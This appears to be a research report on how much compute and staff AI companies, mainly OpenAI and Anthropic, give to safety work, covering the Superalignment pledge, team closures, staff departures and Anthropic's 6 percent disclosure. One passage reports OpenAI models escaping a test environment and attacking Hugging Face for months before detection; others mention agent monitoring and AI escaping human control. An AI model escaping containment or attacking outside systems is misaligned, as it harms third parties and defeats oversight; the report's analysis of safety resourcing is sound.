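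Altman and Brockman neither denied the complaint that the team had run short of compute nor gave a figure. That isn't an admission, because companies seldom publish their internal budgets. OpenAI later told the senators that the pledge covered safety work across the company. This doesn't contradict the insiders, because the team could have received 1 to 2 percent while OpenAI counted other teams' compute towards the rest of the pledge.

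### How far to trust the witnesses

These accounts probably come from between about six and a dozen people. Kahn had about six sources, TechCrunch had at least one, and Farrow and Marantz had four for their percentage, but the same people may have spoken to more than one publication. Even six is a lot for a team of about 25, although some of them may have worked with the team rather than on it. The accounts agree on the main facts, but this agreement would be weaker evidence if much of it came from the same people.

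All of these witnesses were close to a team that had competed for resources and lost, and most research teams want more compute than they get. That is a good reason to discount a general complaint about shortage. There is less reason to doubt the specific claim that the allocation never came close to 20 percent, because OpenAI had records that could refute the claim if it were false and didn't publish them.

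Members of the team would have known what they asked for and what McGrew told them. To calculate a percentage, they also needed to know the company's total compute, which Leike was more likely to know than a junior researcher. The evidence that managers refused requests is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 1 to 2 percent. But even a large error in that figure wouldn't close the gap with OpenAI's pledge. If the four people had overestimated the company's total compute fivefold, the team's true share would have been 5 to 10 percent.

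OpenAI's exit agreements are part of the reason so few people gave their names. Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign terms that let it take back their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if they criticised the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. OpenAI had told staff they would also lose the equity if they refused to sign. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. On 18 May he posted that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", according to the timeline in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. Kahn's sources still withheld their names in the article he published three days later.

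Anonymity makes the testimony harder to test, because nobody outside the newsrooms can question the sources or examine their motives. But the exit terms don't make the testimony less likely to be true. They penalised criticism, so a former member who thought the team had received its fair share could have said so openly. None of Kahn's sources thought so. Leike published his criticism the day before Altman's assurance, so he was apparently risking his own equity. That makes him more credible and might also explain why he was so restrained.

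No budget or allocation record for the team is public. Tech Brew reported that Farrow and Marantz had hundreds of pages of internal documents, including memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. But Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, before the team existed, and the reporters attribute the 1 to 2 percent figure to people, not to a document.

### Testimony in the 2026 trial

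Several of the people involved testified under oath in the spring of 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he claimed that the company had betrayed its nonprofit founding. Before the jurors arrived, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The published accounts of Sutskever's and Murati's testimony contain nothing about the team's compute.

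Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed in testimony that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the board vote. He was therefore already considering it in November 2022, about eight months before OpenAI announced the team and its pledge. He also spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, and set it out in a 52-page document at the board's request.

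This slightly supports the source who thought the team was in difficulty from the start, because its most influential advocate had lost confidence in the chief executive before the team existed. But the testimony doesn't establish that Altman knew or that it affected anyone's budget. The loss of confidence also means that Sutskever would not be a neutral witness if he ever described the team's compute publicly.

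Murati could probably say more about the refusals than anyone else who testified. In a sworn video deposition, which Harrison Dupré (2026) reported on in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, she said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Her testimony is evidence of how OpenAI handled a safety procedure, but it doesn't confirm or contradict the remark about the pledge that Farrow and Marantz attribute to her.

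## What staff counts and team closures show

Outsiders can count staff more easily than chips, so staff numbers are an obvious place to look for signs that a developer is putting more or less into safety. But companies and their critics disagree about who counts as safety staff.

### Who belongs in the count

The clearest count for OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked there on governance from 2022 until April 2024. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that about 16 of them remained in August 2024. He had left by then, so he presumably relied on friends still at the company for the second number.

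Kokotajlo's estimate fits the other evidence. Goldman named eight researchers who had left after Sutskever and Leike, so ten of the roughly 14 people who left have been named. Kahn had put the Superalignment team at about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it that May. If all 25 were among the 30 people in Kokotajlo's estimate, at least nine of them had left by August.

Kokotajlo thought the staff who left were "sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, though he couldn't speak for all of them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but this doesn't contradict his numbers.

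His group included people concerned with future AGI but excluded those who worked on the safety of the models OpenAI was already selling. Leike's July 2023 estimates for the Superalignment team and for the much larger group aligning current models show how much this exclusion matters. The table takes the larger group as 100 to 300 people and, to simplify the arithmetic, assumes that OpenAI had 1,000 employees. The figures for the last two groups are invented. Trust-and-safety staff enforce a company's rules on how customers use its products.

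| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| The Superalignment team | 20 | 2% |
| Also people aligning current models | 120 to 320 | 12 to 32% |
| Also policy staff (20) | 140 to 340 | 14 to 34% |
| Also safeguards and trust-and-safety staff (60) | 200 to 400 | 20 to 40% |

On these numbers, OpenAI could have truthfully announced that a fifth of its staff worked on safety, even though only 2 percent were studying how to control AI smarter than people. A critic who cited only the 2 percent would also have been accurate, but would have left out a hundred people whose work made ChatGPT safer. The definition of safety staff also changes how serious departures look. Fourteen departures are nearly half of a group of 30, but only 7 percent of a group of 200.

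Outsiders who try to compare companies face the same problem with less information. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work on AI safety across many organisations. Its author explained in a comment that he had guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff focused on safety, and that some guesses may have been too high. At a company of 1,000 people, guessing 10 percent instead of 5 percent adds 50 people, more than Kokotajlo's whole group. Such estimates can give a rough idea of the size of the field, but they can't show whether one developer added or cut safety staff in a particular year.

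By 2026 it was harder to say who at OpenAI would still belong in Kokotajlo's group. Tech Brew reported that when Farrow and Marantz asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from wiping out or permanently disempowering humanity), an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may not have known the term. Altman told the same reporters that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", but that category is too loose for anyone to count its staff reliably.

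### The closures, in order

In 2023, Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team and Meta split up its Responsible AI team. Both teams dealt mainly with the harms of existing products, so a count like Kokotajlo's would not have included their members. The teams OpenAI has closed since then did work closer to the subject of its 2023 pledge.

After Superalignment, OpenAI next closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for more capable AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that the team would close. According to Quartz, a group working on economics moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined other teams. heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence* reported that OpenAI gave no reason for the closure. In a statement carried by NBC DFW, the company said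 it fully supported Brundage's decision to do policy research outside the industry.

Brundage left by choice, and Obsolete, an AI newsletter by a freelance journalist, reported that one of his reasons was the limits OpenAI placed on what he could publish. Kokotajlo had similarly complained to Goldman of a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. Neither complaint would show up in a staff count, since a company can keep a team at full size and still restrict what it publishes.

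OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI said the team had six or seven people, who would do similar work in their new jobs, and called the change routine restructuring for a fast-growing company.

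It is doubtful that this was a safety team. Platformer wrote that OpenAI created it in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Data Phoenix said the team explained that mission to employees and the public, and had some responsibility for keeping OpenAI's internal operations consistent with it. The team had seven people and mainly did communication work, so the technology news site TNW seems wrong to call it Superalignment's successor. Closing it probably reduced OpenAI's safety research very little.

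The Preparedness team matters more. OpenAI set it up in 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 to work on healthcare applications. OpenAI then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that a committee of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken over all of its governance. So OpenAI had spread much of this work across several teams more than a year before reports that it had closed the Preparedness team.

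In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, a job he held for about five months. In July, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, whom it made vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left that month. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* noted that the merger was the second of its kind in less than two years.

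The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. An update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

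The two sides agree on most of the facts. Senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risks, nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro has moved to studying AI that improves itself. They disagree about whether what remains is still a team. It has no head or staff of its own, so it is hard to call it one, and the Financial Times' description seems closer to the truth. But if one executive oversees all the specialists, TNW went too far in its original article when it said that no single team had the whole picture any more.

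### One safety team or many

OpenAI's leaders present these changes as an improvement. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in July that integration would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Greg Brockman made the same argument about Preparedness, saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

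There is a good practical case for placing safety staff in the teams that build models. A separate safety team may learn about a problem only when a model is nearly finished and the problem is harder to fix. Engineers may also file away warnings and forget them, because the people who write the risk assessments aren't the people who build the model. A specialist in biological risk who works alongside the training team can suggest different training data months earlier. TNW pointed out that many security organisations have made the same change for the same reason.

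Critics reply that safety staff lose independence when they report to the people responsible for releasing models. If Jain's specialists want to delay a launch, they have to persuade managers whose success depends on launching. The head of a separate team can at least take the disagreement to the chief executive as those managers' equal. After Mądry was reassigned in 2024, a former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete that "at a certain point" Mądry had been the only empowered person in a safety-focused role.

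A separate safety team also has its own budget. If a company instead spreads 20 safety researchers over five product teams, each group of four competes with its teammates for chips, and the team's manager can turn down a safety experiment in favour of a product one without anyone outside the team knowing. The total compute for safety could fall by half even though nobody decided to halve it.

Dispersal also makes it harder for employees to follow the company's safety work. Another former employee wrote to Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed", and that they could never really tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. If insiders couldn't tell, outsiders would have very little chance of checking a pledge.

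Much of the disagreement probably comes from treating all safety work as alike. Testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge, or training it to refuse certain requests, has to happen alongside the model's development, and the people who do it benefit from being close to that development. Research on controlling AI that doesn't exist yet, and advice on whether the world is ready for AGI, aren't part of developing any particular product. A product team that took on such work would usually put tasks with deadlines first. Chen and Brockman's argument is therefore fairly convincing for Preparedness, but much weaker for the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams.

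A company can put its specialists in product teams and still give them a separate budget and a head who reports to the board. OpenAI has partly done this by putting a head of safety over the specialists, but she reports through the research organisation.

### Output and retention

If dispersal weakened safety work, the effects should eventually appear in what the company produces, but the evidence so far is mixed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies. It credited OpenAI's broader set of tests and more varied work with outside testers. By then OpenAI had closed three teams and said it was spreading preparedness work over several others, so the ranking gives some support to the companies' case for dispersal. But the index came out in July 2026,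 around the time of the merger and before the reported end of Preparedness, so it can't reflect the latest changes.

Anthropic led the other five areas of the index and had the highest overall grade. It has named safety groups, including an alignment science group and a Cognitive Oversight team. Meta, which had broken up its Responsible AI team in 2023, rose from sixth place to fourth. These rankings are too crude to settle whether central safety teams work better. Anthropic's lead could support the case for central teams, but Anthropic differs from OpenAI in many other ways, and the index credits its transparency and governance as well as its research.

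Two events in the summer of 2026 don't settle the question either. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TNW wrote that the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it. The Preparedness team still existed during those months, so having a central team was not enough to prevent the kind of event it was meant to anticipate. In early August, days after the team's reported closure, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber abilities had reached a threshold that the company calls critical. OpenAI could still hold back a model without a separate Preparedness team, but it was applying a framework that the team had built, and it hasn't said who made the decision. A better test will come after a year or two, when the framework needs revising and the people who wrote it have moved on.

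Staff retention is clearer evidence against OpenAI. Besides the departures that Kokotajlo counted, most of its senior safety staff have left or changed jobs. In May 2024 the company named five senior employees to a new Safety and Security Committee. According to Obsolete, by April 2025 John Schulman and Lilian Weng had left OpenAI, Mądry had changed jobs, and only the head of security and the chief scientist were still in the same or similar roles. Achiam left within about six months of becoming chief futurist.

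The three heads of Preparedness, by contrast, all stayed at OpenAI after giving up the job. Mądry moved to reasoning and Candela to healthcare, while Scandinaro kept a narrower safety role. A count of people leaving the company would show no loss here, though two of the three had stopped leading safety work. To be useful, a retention figure for safety has to count people who move to other work inside the company as losses.

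The closures may not have caused the departures. Brundage had already decided to leave when he announced the end of his team, and the eight researchers Goldman named may have left over the company's direction rather than its team structure. Leaders who lose internal arguments tend to quit, and the company then has a practical reason to close a team with nobody to run it. The departures still support the critics' point about senior advocates. When a safety team closes, its members usually find other jobs at the company, but the company may not replace its leader in the meetings where executives allocate compute.

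### The departures of 2026

Several people who left OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 wrote publicly about their reasons. Their statements are useful evidence about priorities, but they contain almost no figures, and the best-known one came from someone who had not worked on safety.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so his resignation would not have changed the count of safety staff. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

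Two of Anthropic's safety leaders publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept companies building. According to Nolan, executives at both companies have argued instead that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, since more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time.

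Hubinger's admission is more informative about resources than Coxon's accusation. If the person in charge of alignment science doesn't think the company is on track, either the company is devoting too few resources to the problem or more resources wouldn't help. He didn't say which. Hiring more staff would make sense only if the problem were a shortage of people.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement became news. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He said this was not about one company. As a former member of the team he was well placed to judge, though he gave no numbers for its staff or compute. He was moving to the evaluation organisation METR, so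 the field as a whole did not lose him.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in early October, worked closer to its products. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That role would put him outside Kokotajlo's narrow group but inside most companies' definition of safety staff. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He called the company's culture broken in an NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

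Robinson mainly objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. This does not contradict his criticism, because a company can improve its safeguards after every failure and still have more failures.

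His account points to time before a launch, a resource that none of the usual pledges covers. The Financial Times had reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions were not "very fair" and that the company's practices were still rigorous. If the report was right, more safety staff could not have fully made up for the lost time, because some tests take weeks however many people run them.

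Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. That is partly because the company hired quickly, but it also means that few of the people now responsible for the 2023 compute pledge were there when OpenAI made it.

Bot Mutiny also mentioned reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. The dismissals have no known connection to Robinson's resignation. They reduced the number of safety staff, but they are not evidence that OpenAI wanted a smaller safety staff.

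On 8 October, in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded employees of frontier AI companies to quit. He argued that the companies had given safety research a lower priority and that their safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough. He admitted there were real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. He also stood to benefit if employees left, since he was recruiting for LawZero, his Montreal nonprofit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than 200 million dollars to its work.

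Whether he is right depends on what a safety researcher can do in each place. Studying the newest unreleased models requires being inside a company, and if the most worried people leave, those who remain may press less hard for compute and delays. But a researcher whose requests for compute are always refused, or who can't publish, loses much less by leaving. The evidence about the Superalignment team suggests that some of OpenAI's researchers were in that position by early 2024.

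If many people followed Bengio's advice, staff counts would become harder to interpret. Suppose a developer promises to employ 100 safety researchers, and 20 of them leave for LawZero. It now employs 80, though it has cut no posts and may be trying to fill every vacancy. If it instead pledged to fund 100 posts, and regularly reported how many were filled and how long the others had been vacant, outsiders could tell whether it couldn't keep its safety researchers or had stopped hiring them.

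## What companies report about safety's share of their compute

Outsiders can't use the number of safety researchers at a company to work out how much compute those researchers get. Anthropic published a direct estimate on 17 September 2026 that safety research took about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July.

Anthropic released the estimate with two other metrics, days after Dario Amodei called on AI developers to coordinate a slowdown. One covered AI's part in the company's own research, about 26 percent of which Claude "led", according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The other covered the oversight of AI agents. A monitoring system blocked about 0.002 percent of their actions. Wheatley reported that Anthropic also described its methods so that other developers could make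 the same measurements.

### What Anthropic counted

According to IT之家, Anthropic's estimate of safety research's share of its compute excluded any work that improved both safety and capabilities. It also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse. Anthropic called the estimate conservative for these reasons.

The first exclusion could be large. Under Anthropic's rule, the Superalignment team's plan to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems might not count as safety research, because the method can also improve products. If another 5 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to projects with both purposes, counting them would have raised the safety share from 6 percent to 11 percent.

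If Anthropic applied this strict rule correctly, 6 percent is a minimum. But Anthropic did the sorting itself, before the embedded evaluators it plans to bring in could check the result. The true figure could be lower if it wrongly counted some capabilities research as safety.

News reports differ on what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 described it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, which is research that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes described it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which would not measure safety work. IT之家's report is probably right, because it is more detailed and appeared within a day of the disclosure. In that case, safety's share of compute is about twice as large in AI-driven research as in research overall, and less than 6 percent in the rest. For example, if AI-driven research took a quarter of research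 compute, safety would get 12 percent of that quarter and 4 percent of the other three-quarters.

Anthropic cautioned that its metrics were prototypes and that comparing developers would require common methods and independent verification. It also cautioned that a compute share doesn't capture the whole safety effort. This limitation matters most for research that needs few chips. In defining capabilities work, Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for limiting the speed of AI development but would be a poor way to judge safety work. A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's behaviour may find a serious problem and use almost no compute.

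A single week may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a developer uses the same amount of research compute every week. Its safety researchers use 6 percent of it in seven weeks out of eight, and 30 percent in the eighth, when they run a large experiment. Their average share is 9 percent, but a figure from any one week would be either 6 or 30 percent. Anthropic's share may not vary like this, but outsiders would need figures for more weeks to know. According to IT之家, the company hopes to keep publishing this kind of data.

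### Converting a share of research into a share of everything

Readers can convert Anthropic's percentage into a share of all compute only if they know how much of the total goes to research. Dean and Larsen's November 2026 breakdown illustrates the arithmetic, but it is not any company's data.

Its shares add up to 98 percent: 64 percent for capabilities research, 19 for customers, 7 for idle chips, 4 for safeguards and 4 for other research. The remaining 2 percent is customer use that the company feeds back into training, for instance by training a new model on the output. Dean and Larsen count this as capabilities research, which raises that share to 66 percent.

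If those 2 parts counted as research, other research's share of research compute would fall only from 5.9 percent (4 parts in 68) to 5.7 percent (4 in 70). Treating all 4 parts as safety research is a simplification, because Dean and Larsen define the category as research with minimal effects on capabilities, which could include work unrelated to safety.

The table shows the different safety shares this one company could report. The last row assumes it also counts a tenth of its capabilities research as safety.

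| Work counted as safety | Total | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Other research | All compute except idle chips | 4 ÷ 93 | 4.3% |
| Other research | Research | 4 ÷ 68 | 5.9% |
| Other research and safeguards | All compute | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Other research and safeguards | Research and safeguards | 8 ÷ 72 | 11% |
| Other research, safeguards and a tenth of capabilities research | Research and safeguards | 14.4 ÷ 72 | 20% |

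The company could report 4 percent or 20 percent without reallocating any compute. Anthropic's method is closest to the third row, which lowers the share by defining safety narrowly but raises it by dividing by a fairly small total.

By the same arithmetic, if research took between half and four-fifths of Anthropic's compute that week, the 6 percent would be roughly 3 to 5 percent of the company's total. This range leaves out the compute used by safety classifiers, which would raise the share.

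Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate to slow down. Dean and Larsen's example suggests that the shift could be very large and easy to misread. After the slowdown they describe, capabilities research falls to 19 percent of the company's compute, other research rises to 11 percent, and customers get 51 percent. Safety's share of research compute is then 11/30, or 37 percent. That share is six times what it was before the slowdown, although compute for safety research has less than tripled.

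Safety's share of research compute would rise even if safety researchers got no additional compute. If the company cut capabilities research to 19 percent of its compute, kept other research at 4 percent and used all the freed chips to serve customers, safety's share of research compute would rise from 6 to 17 percent. A developer that slows down should therefore publish the amount of compute its safety researchers use along with their share of the total.

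### Why 6 percent can't be compared with OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI's 20 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent can't be compared directly because they are shares of different totals. OpenAI promised safety 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, while Anthropic's figure is a share of the research compute it used in one week three years later. AI companies' compute has grown so fast that Anthropic's 6 percent could easily be more compute than OpenAI's 20 percent.

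In the invented example used earlier for OpenAI's pledge, the 2023 stock yields 100 units of compute a year, and the company's total reaches 2,700 units in the year from July 2026. The pledge requires a fifth of the 2023 stock, or 20 units a year, under the more generous even schedule. Suppose 68 percent of the 2,700 units go to research, as in Dean and Larsen's example, and safety gets 6 percent of that research compute. Safety research then uses about 110 units a year, more than five times what the pledge requires. If the company had promised a fifth of its current compute, as many people thought OpenAI had, it would have to give safety 540 units, about five times what safety uses.

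The two companies' figures also cover different work. OpenAI pledged compute to aligning superintelligence and didn't exclude research that also improved its products. Anthropic's figure isn't limited to superintelligence, but it excludes research that serves both safety and products. It is also an estimate of compute already used, whereas OpenAI's was a pledge.

The 1 to 2 percent that insiders said the Superalignment team received is a closer comparison, because it also describes actual use. Anthropic's figure is higher, and would probably still be higher as a share of all compute. But it covers safety research across the whole company, while the insiders' estimate covers only one team at OpenAI, where other researchers also worked on making current models safer. The estimates are also more than two years apart. They don't establish that Anthropic has treated safety research better than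 OpenAI did.

### What other developers have disclosed

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published no well-known equivalent of Anthropic's figure, though one of them may have released a number that attracted little notice. OpenAI's closest figure is perhaps the 20 percent overhead of the monitoring it introduced in August 2026. Under Dean and Larsen's breakdown, that compute would count as safeguards, which Anthropic's 6 percent excludes.

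OpenAI and Anthropic have since published records of their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released his company's record in November 2026, and Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his company's on 4 December. Labs "rarely share this kind of data", Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The records are evidence of how quickly capabilities are improving, but they don't show how much compute went to safety.

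A developer's failure to report what share of its compute goes to safety is weak evidence that the share is low. The company may not log its computing jobs by purpose, or it may not want competitors to learn how it divides its compute. It also has little to gain from publishing first, because critics can call its number low and nobody can show that other companies' numbers are lower. Regular reports from every developer would remove this disadvantage.

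In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that companies regularly disclose how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the figures. He would like the results to be public but considers this less necessary than verification. That may be right for a slowdown, since an auditor could confirm to each company that the others were complying. But when a company has made a public pledge, the public needs at least to be told what the auditor concluded.

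Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations goes some way towards this. Amodei's second essay on slowing AI development, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), also proposes evaluators with employee-like access across the industry as a principle for legislation. But access alone may not produce clear answers. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Hours of chip use should be easier to interpret than evidence about how much AI is speeding up research, although an evaluator would still have to judge which jobs were safety work.

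To work out how much compute safety researchers had, outsiders would need the company's total as well as a verified percentage. An Epoch AI analysis had no great estimate of how much compute each leading developer uses. Hannah Ritchie, a researcher at the data publication Our World in Data, wants companies to start by publishing the compute used to train each model. She argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026) that they already know these numbers and could release them right away. Outsiders could then compare these amounts with the compute used for other research, but they still wouldn't know the company's total.

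Anthropic's share prospectus, which it had filed by late October 2026, is another possible source. US rules require a company going public to report what it spends on research and development, but not to separate safety from the rest. A safety budget in dollars would also be hard to convert into a compute share, because research spending includes salaries. A team of highly paid people who run few experiments could use much of the budget but very little compute.

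### Whether 6 percent is low

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a number that outsiders can criticise. It defined the total and the dates, and it left out work that would have made safety's share look larger. According to Wheatley, the company wanted to narrow the gap between what frontier developers and the public know. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about its pledge.

A 6 percent share is still small for a company that presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. For every GPU-hour of safety research that week, Anthropic used nearly 16 on research it did not count as safety. Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, has said the company isn't clearly on track to align superintelligence. It is hard to see why Anthropic would keep the share at 6 percent if more compute would help his researchers.

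Critics in the autumn of 2026 mostly objected to Anthropic's broader conduct, but some of their complaints concerned its use of compute. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed its massive internal use of compute to speed up AI research among his criticisms. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replied that this was ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. The dates support him, since Anthropic measured its compute in July and he made the call in September. His reply would be less persuasive if a 2027 measurement gave a similar result.

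Amodei also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, including strong safeguards against biological misuse. Those safeguards probably use some of the classifier compute that the 6 percent figure leaves out, so he can fairly object when people treat that figure as everything Anthropic does for safety. The objection is a weaker answer to people who worry about future systems, because blocking dangerous questions about biology doesn't help much with aligning a superintelligence.

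In November, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the centre had signed a joint statement against the company. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. A research budget with 6 percent for safety fits that accusation, but it would also fit a plan to do most of the safety research later.

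In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it has such a plan. CA23 thinks the company means to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. If Anthropic moved all its research compute to safety during that pause, one month would provide as much safety compute as nearly 17 months at the July rate, which makes a low share today look less alarming.

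But CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed and predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead to use. Even with enough chips, researchers couldn't do 17 months of work in one month. They would have to design experiments and learn from each one before choosing the next, unless AI systems could do most of that for them. Compute is probably more useful to safety researchers if they get it before a pause, because they can use what they learn to plan the research they do during it.

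The best evidence of whether 6 percent is too little would be how often Anthropic refuses its safety researchers' requests for compute. If the researchers get nearly everything they ask for, the company may need more researchers or better ideas before extra chips would help. If managers often refuse, as OpenAI's reportedly did with the Superalignment team, then 6 percent is too low by the standards of the company's own staff. Anthropic could publish how much compute the researchers requested and how much they received, and embedded evaluators could ask them whether they had stopped requesting more.

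## What published research and outside scorecards show

Several outside groups have tried to judge developers' safety work from what the companies publish, since they can read it without the companies' cooperation. Some counted safety papers, and others scored companies on long lists of criteria, a few of which concern safety research or safety staff. None measured how much compute or money a company gives its own safety researchers.

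### Three counts of safety papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The papers describe technical work on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. Each had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who worked there. Delaney, Guest and Williams assigned each paper to the one topic that fitted best, based on its title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices.

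The largest group, 31 papers, was about improving the use of human feedback in training. Another 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a model's internal calculations mean. Ten covered robustness to unusual inputs and nine covered tests for dangerous capabilities. The other 11 covered power-seeking (3), honesty (3), safety by design (2), making models forget dangerous skills (2) and "model organisms" (1), which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them. OpenAI's 2023 plan for superintelligence alignment included training such models, but a year later the three companies together had only one paper on them.

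Human feedback is also the topic with the most obvious commercial value. Researchers first developed training on human preferences as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots more helpful. Anthropic's 6 percent figure excludes such dual-purpose work, so it would probably leave out some of the research behind these 31 papers.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader definition. It identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) contributed to 383 of them, and six American universities to the other 795. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help select the papers and sort them into eight topics, including bias and privacy as well as alignment. They divided credit for each paper by authorship,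 so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper. This method gives a developer no credit for papers by outside researchers it funded.

By this count, Google DeepMind published the most safety papers. Anthropic and OpenAI published far fewer papers on generative AI of any kind (62 and 64, compared with Google DeepMind's 969), but other researchers cited their safety work more. The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, while research on bias came largely from universities.

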